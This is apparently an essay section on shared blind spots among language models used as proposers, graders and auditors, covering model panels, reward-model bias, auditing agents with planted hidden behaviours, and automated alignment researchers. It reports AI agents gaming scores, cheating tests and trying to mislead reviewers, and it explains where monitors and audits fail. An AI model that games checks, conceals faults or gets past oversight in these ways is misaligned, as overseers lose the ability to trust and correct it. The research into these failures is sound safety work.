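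Dividing 50 answers among many models didn't improve on the best single model either, at least on the ten questions Liu and colleagues tested. The best overall model scored 27.1% alone, the best two together scored 27.0%, and all eighteen scored 22.5%. But when the researchers picked models at random, the average score rose from 20.9% with one model to 24.3% with ten. Mixing models helps most when the designer doesn't know which one is good, which is usually the case with an unfamiliar task.

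This score doesn't measure coverage of confounds. A perfect score requires 200 good, distinct answers, but those could still leave out the most important one.

### Panels with a fixed budget

A mixed panel usually produces more answers than a single model, so a fair comparison gives both the same number. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 113 forecasting questions in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, using a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

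They then removed each member in turn and looked for the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 made the best team about 1.7 points worse, and removing the specially trained model made it 0.6 points worse. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini made a difference of less than 0.1 points, since each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. As with the designer's auditor, testing each model alone would have undervalued Grok 4.

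The researchers couldn't test whether five forecasts from one model would have done better, because they had collected only three per model. They also used the same questions to choose the teams and to score them, and gave no confidence intervals, so differences of a point or two may not hold on other questions.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested whether models should discuss their answers. Eighty teams of three small open models either debated for three rounds or gave nine separate answers and took a majority vote. Voting was slightly more accurate (89.4% versus 88.4%). A team's accuracy depended on how strong its members were, and teams gained nothing from including more model families once the researchers accounted for strength.

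Some teams of weaker models beat their best member by more than ten points. However, each team gave nine answers and its best member gave only one, so asking the best member nine times would probably have produced part of the gain. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) describes a control of this kind for its own multi-round procedure, with the strongest model in every role, and attributes the procedure's gains to the mixture.

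Ferreira and colleagues also tried to vary one model's answers by giving its copies different personas. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three of the tasks, and three very different ones lowered it less. But more varied personas did not make the copies disagree more in their first answers. So a designer who asks one model to answer as a roboticist, a radiologist and an accident investigator in turn may get less variety than she expects. The evidence is indirect, since the personas were eccentric characters, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and the questions had one right answer.

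### Finding what another reviewer missed

Almost all of this evidence concerns wrong answers to questions that somebody has already asked, whereas a model that overlooks a confound fails to mention it at all. Two models that recognize the same confounds when shown them might still list different ones unprompted. Searching for errors in documents or code is a closer parallel, because a reviewer has to notice a fault that nobody has pointed out.

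*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared pairs of reviews of work containing 150 known errors. Two reviews by the same model together found 64 errors, while one review from each of two different models found 85. Over three runs, the mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and the same-model pairs found 30–43%.

This is good evidence that a second model can help with omissions, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The two reviews in the mixed pair found 56 and 64 errors separately. The review that found 64 matched the combined total of the two same-model reviews, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Two reviews by the better model would have shown whether it did.

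The figures also give k for real omissions. Both reviews found 35 of the 150 errors and both missed 65, so they agreed on 100, or 67%. Independent reviewers with the same success rates would have agreed on 52%, so k is 0.31. That is about half the 0.63 for the designer and model in the invented example, but still well above zero.

Searches for security flaws in software also benefited from several models. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), 24 configurations each searched the same code twice and together found 265 confirmed flaws. The strongest configuration found 160, and 38 were found by only one model. But the full set ran 48 searches and the strongest configuration ran only two. A single search found only 68–91% of what the same model found in two, so more searches by the strongest model would probably have closed part of the gap. The 265 don't include flaws that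 every model missed.

*PROBE* (2026) also found that, on average, only 57% of the findings from one run of GPT-5.6 Luna appeared in another run, and 63% for Muse Spark 1.3. A comparison that gives one model a single attempt will therefore credit a second model with findings that the first would have made on another try. *PROBE* also reports that coding agents find different bugs from the ones that a program's maintainers fix. This is some evidence against the idea that models and people notice the same things, although maintainers may notice a bug and leave it unfixed because it seems unimportant.

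*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that adding a second model did not help. Five models reviewed 150 samples of code, and combining another model's findings with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 added false alarms but few additional bugs. None of the five models found anything in 19 of the samples. The study's overall score penalizes false alarms, which a designer can tolerate better than a programmer can, but even a designer would have gained little from so few extra bugs.

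Even these tests may be easier than naming a confound. A reviewer can find a bug by reading the code carefully, but a description of CoinRun contains no error to find.

### A second source that differs in kind

Using a model with a different design may achieve little if both models read the same text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of model for scoring writing against written criteria. Three language models judged 84 cases that one of the cheaper models had confidently gotten wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats would be expected. One explanation in the paper is that the criteria clearly favored one answer for the text, so every judge reached that answer and differed from the human label. A description of a robot task could mislead several proposers in the same way.

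Choosing models with different training data is more promising. The specially trained forecaster was one of the two members whose removal most hurt Aitchison and colleagues' team of models, and they suggest that Grok 4's independence may come from unusual training data. A designer could look for a model trained on accident investigations or equipment logs. Such a model would help only if those records describe causes that robotics papers leave out.

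She could also give the second model different evidence. One model might read the task description while the other examines the training levels or watches video of the robot. She could do this with two copies of the same model, so using different evidence may matter more than using models from different developers.

A method that doesn't use text, such as the adversary in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, doesn't share the assumptions that language models learn from text, but it can't move anything a programmer has fixed in place. A language model can suggest moving a fixed object, and the adversary can test whether moving it makes a difference.

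A designer can test any source she is considering on confounds that caused past failures and that her first model didn't predict, using projects that neither model could have read about. If the first model missed twenty of these confounds, a candidate that names six of them is a better partner than one that names only one.

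## When the same model designs training and audits it

A designer who asks a language model what to randomize can also ask it to write the tests and grade the results. Suppose she is training a robot arm to pick up cups. The model lists lighting, cup shapes, textures, friction and camera position as factors to vary, but leaves the table 75 cm high in every simulated scene. The arm learns to lower its gripper to a fixed height instead of locating the cup. For tests, the model suggests dim light, unfamiliar cups and a patterned tablecloth, all on a table of the usual height. The arm passes, although it would drive its gripper into a 90 cm kitchen counter. The model also finds no fault when it grades recordings of these tests, because on a 75 cm table an arm that relies on a fixed height moves just like one that locates the cup.

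One test on a higher table would have revealed the problem, and the model could have thought of table height when designing the training, testing or grading. But if it has the profile from the ten-confound example, an average of 2.9 confounds will go unmentioned across three separate requests, compared with 0.7 if its omissions were independent. If the model instead writes the tests from its own list of factors, as it may well do when it handles the whole job in one session, all 4.2 confounds missing from that list go untested.

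Unlike the robot's grader, which has no bias toward any table height, a model that grades a chatbot may be biased toward the shortcut itself. If it is biased toward confident answers, it will reward confidence during training and score it highly again in the audit.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that research by AI agents will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, partly because agents share weights, data and training, which may make their work more correlated than people's. A discussion of the paper draws a parallel with aviation in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers verified that autopilots met their specifications, yet aircraft flew into the ground with the autopilot working as specified. According to this account, the engineers' own methods could not reveal that they were checking the wrong property, and outside researchers in human factors had to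 describe how pilots lose track of what the automation is doing.

### Omission, selection and concealment

The model in the cup example didn't know that table height mattered. If it had known and kept quiet, the designer would have seen the same passed tests. *Can we safely automate alignment research* discusses these problems separately, starting with failures of evaluation and then adding the possibility of *scheming*, in which a model deliberately works against the people in charge of it.

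To tell an oversight from concealment, the designer needs evidence about the model rather than the robot. She could ask whether table height might matter. A model that had merely overlooked it would probably agree and suggest a test. She could also present the robot as someone else's project, or tell the model in some runs that an expert will check its list. Innocent omissions should be about equally common in all these conditions, whereas concealment should depend on what the model has to gain and whether it expects to be caught. The model's written reasoning may be more direct evidence, though the lack of a confession there is only weak evidence that the omission was innocent.

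It also helps to test an audit on models that aren't trying to hide. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, and used them in a blind test of its audits. It did not train the models to avoid detection, so if an audit misses one, a gap in the audit is a likelier explanation than skilful hiding.

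Mistakes can also become hard to find without anyone hiding them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimization concentrates agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can recognize 90 of them. If developers train the agent until reviewers find nothing wrong, the ten kinds that remain will all be ones the reviewers can't recognize. If a model does the reviewing instead, the remaining mistakes will be the ones that model overlooks.

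### Graders built on the same base model

The grader in chatbot training is often a reward model, which starts out as an ordinary language model. If training on people's preferences replaced that model's earlier biases, it wouldn't matter much which language model a developer started from.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the base model does affect a reward model's values. They studied ten leading open reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 questions, such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" They used word lists from psychology to compare the scores for words about *agency*, or individual achievement (success, skill), with those for words about *communion*, or relationships (love, friends).

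For positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, 2.3 of the ten top-scoring words were agency words for the Llama-based models, compared with none for the Gemma-based models. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, two reward models from one developer were trained on the same preferences, but one gave its highest scores to variations of "freedom" and the other to variations of "love". Christian and colleagues found the same difference between the Llama and Gemma language models before they were made into reward models, including in the versions trained only on text.

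They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical settings and the same set of roughly 77,000 preferences. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In further runs, it took roughly 100,000 preferences to remove most of the gap. Even then, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others. A pair of reward models from another research group kept a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because that group had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

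A developer who trains a Llama chatbot with a Llama-based grader introduces Llama's biases twice, through the chatbot's starting weights and through its rewards. This may add to the tendency of model judges to overrate models that make mistakes like their own. Correcting a bias the developer knows about can also strengthen one she doesn't know about.

But the experiment measured which words a grader scores highly, and a grader that gives high scores to "freedom" may still be good at penalizing reliance on a confound. The results are also mildly encouraging for a designer who wants a second opinion, because Llama and Gemma have different leanings even though both were trained mostly on text that people wrote. A grader built on another base model will therefore differ from the first in some respects, although nobody has shown that it overlooks different confounds.

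### Auditors and planted faults

To find out what an automated auditor misses, researchers need systems whose faults they know, so they plant some. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, tested three agents this way:

- An investigator, which could chat with a model, search its training data and examine its internal activity, had to discover a hidden goal. It succeeded in 13% of runs.
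- An evaluation builder received a description of a behaviour and had to write a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test correctly separated models with the planted behaviour from models without it.
- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read through the many transcripts it flagged.

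The evaluation builder's 88% is for faults that a person had already named. Its failures were mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The investigator tended to stick to its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose from 13% to 42%. If the runs were independent and the combining agent always picked the right answer when a run found it, four runs would be enough to reach 42% and ten to reach 75%. So either the runs repeated one another's mistakes or the combining agent discarded some correct findings. Anthropic had also used this hidden goal while developing the agents, so both measured rates may be higher than for a new case.

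Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 14 planted behaviours. They taught each behaviour to a Llama model in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then trained each version not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models. The auditor, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

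With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. When the auditor had to write these openings itself, success stayed at about 35%, partly because the auditor never tried the tool in two-thirds of the runs.

It reliably found behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion, because they show up in ordinary answers. It did worse on those that appear only under certain conditions. The table shows successes for four of the faults. The lower two rows cover only models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession.

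| Planted behaviour | Ordinary chat | With an extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64, with summaries from Petri |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with summaries from Petri |
| Is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with varied text openings |
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | Rarely | 15 of 16, with the target writing the user's messages |

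For the regulation fault, changing the method helped far more than repeating runs. At one success in 16, the auditor would need about 43 runs of ordinary chat to match a single run with the better tool, although a rate based on one success is very uncertain. In the last row, the target model wrote messages from imaginary users, some of whom claimed to work at Anthropic. The idea that the user's employer might matter therefore came from the target, not from the auditor's text prior.

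A list can narrow an auditor's search. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, which holds conversations based on written instructions called seeds. They used its 106 default seeds, many of them about opportunities for serious sabotage, and gave another auditor summaries of the 50 most worrying conversations. Auditors with the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without. Half of the auditors with summaries spent some of their questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which those without almost never raised. The summaries helped with some faults but lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%.

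Sometimes auditors had the evidence and still missed the fault. One target grew drastically peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a much more familiar fault. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the auditors asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is hard to come up with the right hypothesis but easy to check one.

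Some of these failures come from how the targets were trained rather than from a shared prior. The developers had trained the targets to conceal their behaviours, and average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of target to 22.2% on the hardest. The behaviours and the auditor's prior were the same for both kinds, so a shared prior can't explain that difference.

### Who chooses the planted faults

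Somebody has to think of a fault before planting it, so a test made of planted faults can't include one that nobody thought of. This can make an auditor look better than it is. Suppose a person with the designer's profile from the ten-confound example writes down the faults she can think of and plants them all. She will plant 5.4 salient faults and 0.4 obscure ones on average. An auditor with the same profile will find

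(5.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 5.8 ≈ 84%

of them, although it would name only 58% of the ten confounds that matter. The auditor with different weaknesses, who names 54% of the ten, will find only 51% of the planted ones. The test therefore exaggerates the advantage of the auditor who thinks like the planter, although the other one would help the designer more.

AuditBench is probably less vulnerable to this than a test that plants only obvious behaviours. Its 14 behaviours include familiar worries such as flattery, deference and made-up citations, but also defensiveness about the dignity of inanimate objects. But researchers chose them all, and a Claude model wrote the example conversations used to train the target models to show them. The auditor was also a Claude model, so it may have found another Claude's version of a fault easier to recognize. Testing the same targets with another developer's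 model as auditor would show whether this mattered.

Planted faults may be unusual in other ways. Anthropic warns that artificial behaviours may not resemble those of real models. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves clear traces inside it, which could make the model easier to audit than one whose fault arose by accident.

The scoring may also hide useful findings. Llama had some faults before anyone planted more, and an auditor got no credit for reporting one of these, even though a designer could need to know about it. Someone could run new tests on the original Llama to count how many of the guesses that matched no planted fault were true.

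As with proposers, a fairer test would use failures that people found only after the auditor's training ended, though it would still leave out any that nobody has found yet.

### Automated researchers and ten named failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 do most of the work of repairing a model. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and received a score, then tried again.

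The score came from three to five published tests of the failure. For each test, it measured how much of the possible improvement the method achieved,

(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score),

and then took the geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two tests and 10% on a third would score 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

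The best methods scored between 26% for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. They also improved results on a test of each failure that the agents had never seen, and they worked on larger models.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so even a modest method would have won.

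People had already identified the failures, and the agents' instructions defined each one as a specific behaviour and listed the tests that would measure it. The study therefore shows that a model can find good remedies for a fault once someone has identified it, which is closer to choosing ranges, as DrEureka did, than to naming a missing factor. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a limitation, because an agent needs a test to improve against. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of models from what was known about the previous one. Its predictions could be tested fairly, because the failures would come to light afterwards.

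The agents' proposals varied little. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% used the same basic technique, which the agents took from a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used one family of methods. Chen and colleagues also started the five agents from five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks. They sorted the proposals into eight families and measured variety by entropy, which converts to an effective number of equally common families. The mixed start gave 3.7 effective families, compared with 2.8 when all five agents started from the same human idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run every group was down to about 1.3.

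The narrow exploration did not hurt the results, since teams that explored more widely did no better. But the agents had a score that showed when a familiar method worked. An agent listing confounds before training has no such score to show that its list is too narrow.

The best human idea for reducing deception and the agents' best method had the same core. Both trained the model to give the answer it would give without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. Drawing on the same literature would produce this kind of overlap. But this is only one case, and the rules let people use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas, though not to come up with them.

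Claude models also did much of the checking. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the agents' code before training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge in open-ended conversations with the trained models. The study was less circular than this suggests, because the main scores came from tests other researchers had published, and the study's organizers had inspected about 25 examples from each by hand.

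The check on general abilities shows how a real change can pass. It covered mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and it rejected a method only if the drop in score was too large to be chance, in practice more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The score for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them, but every method passed. If the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times. Some of the methods shared a starting model, so the true odds are less extreme, but there was probably a real loss that the check could not detect by testing each method separately. A loss in an ability that the check didn't measure would not have appeared in the results at all.

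Chen and colleagues also found some deliberate cheating. Another monitor read the agents' reasoning and flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. One planned to include a forbidden imitation of a test and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Such reasoning is evidence of intent, which a list of omitted factors could not provide. But the monitor can only catch an agent that writes its plan down, and Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each case.

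### What laboratories disclose

Developers have begun to use such systems on their own products. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its evaluation builder had written several tests then in use on its production models, and that its red-teaming agent had found behaviours described in the official report on Claude 4. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias with minimal human involvement.

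Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. But the same kind of Petri audit, covering the same ten failures, both guided the work and supplied the final figure. The result therefore doesn't show whether the training reduced any other failures, and Chen and colleagues say that it does not apply to alignment as a whole.

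A similar problem would arise if a laboratory asked its model to estimate how much of the laboratory's research the model does. If the model failed to notice some of what people contribute to a project, such as deciding what to study, it would give itself too much credit. It might equally overlook some of its own work and give itself too little. Experienced staff could rate a sample of the same projects without seeing the model's ratings, which would show whether the model erred and in which direction.

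In another study of automated researchers, Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. It also reports that its agents gamed their scores in ways the human researchers had not anticipated. If that conclusion is right, deciding what to measure is becoming the main job left for people, and giving that job to the same model would be a bad idea.

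Developers can also test each other's models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own alignment tests on the other's leading public models. Anthropic cites the risk of blind spots as one reason for the exercise and reports that it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. But a fault that neither company had considered would have passed both sets of tests. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and their safety teams could too, since they read the same papers.

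### Safeguards that fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines what shared failures mean for *defence in depth*, the strategy of using several safeguards so that one can hold when another fails. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1 and fail independently, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same situations, that probability is 0.1, the same as with a single safeguard.

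Real safeguards probably overlap partly in what they miss, and even a little overlap removes most of the benefit of having ten. Suppose a shared omission defeats all ten in 1% of cases, and otherwise they fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, which is 100 million times what it would be if they were fully independent. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same omission would barely lower that chance.

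Dung and Mai compare seven ways of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. In their table, training on human ratings is vulnerable to five of the seven:

- very large or sudden jumps in ability
- models that learn early to fake good behaviour
- narrow training that makes a model misbehave broadly
- tasks that are about as hard to evaluate as to perform
- dangerous generalization from training to new situations

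By this analysis, if a model gives the ratings instead of people, all five weaknesses remain, and a sixth appears because the rater and the model in training might collude. Using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one leaves the same six.

The confounds in CoinRun belong under dangerous generalization, where Dung and Mai cite the CoinRun experiments. Dangerous generalization is also the most widely shared weakness, affecting every method except a proposed kind of AI system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai's most promising combination of affordable methods has models debate each other and developers adjust the models' internal representations. It addresses nearly every other weakness but is still vulnerable to dangerous generalization.

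The table contains judgments rather than measurements. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say it doesn't cover every method or condition. Two methods with the same mark against them may also fail in different cases. For example, two graders might both generalize badly, one by ignoring table height and the other by ignoring the camera, but each would catch the fault the other missed.

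A competent auditor can still catch a great deal even if it shares the designer's prior. The designer will have left some confounds off the list through carelessness, and a careful second look will restore them. The auditor can also observe the trained system, which the designer could not. Claude Haiku didn't need an unusual imagination to find flattery, because the targets flattered it. An automated auditor can also run thousands of tests that no human team would have time for.

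This reply is strong for faults that show up in ordinary use but weak for those that need a particular condition. In the ten-confound example, a second list with the same profile adds only 0.9 of the 4.2 confounds that the first one missed. Real-world trials can do better because they vary things that nobody listed. If one kitchen in ten has a counter at an unusual height, trials in 20 kitchens have an 88% chance of including at least one, and the arm will fail there even if nobody thought of counter height. If the condition occurs in one kitchen in 10,000, the chance falls to 0.2%, so someone will have to think of the condition and test for it deliberately.
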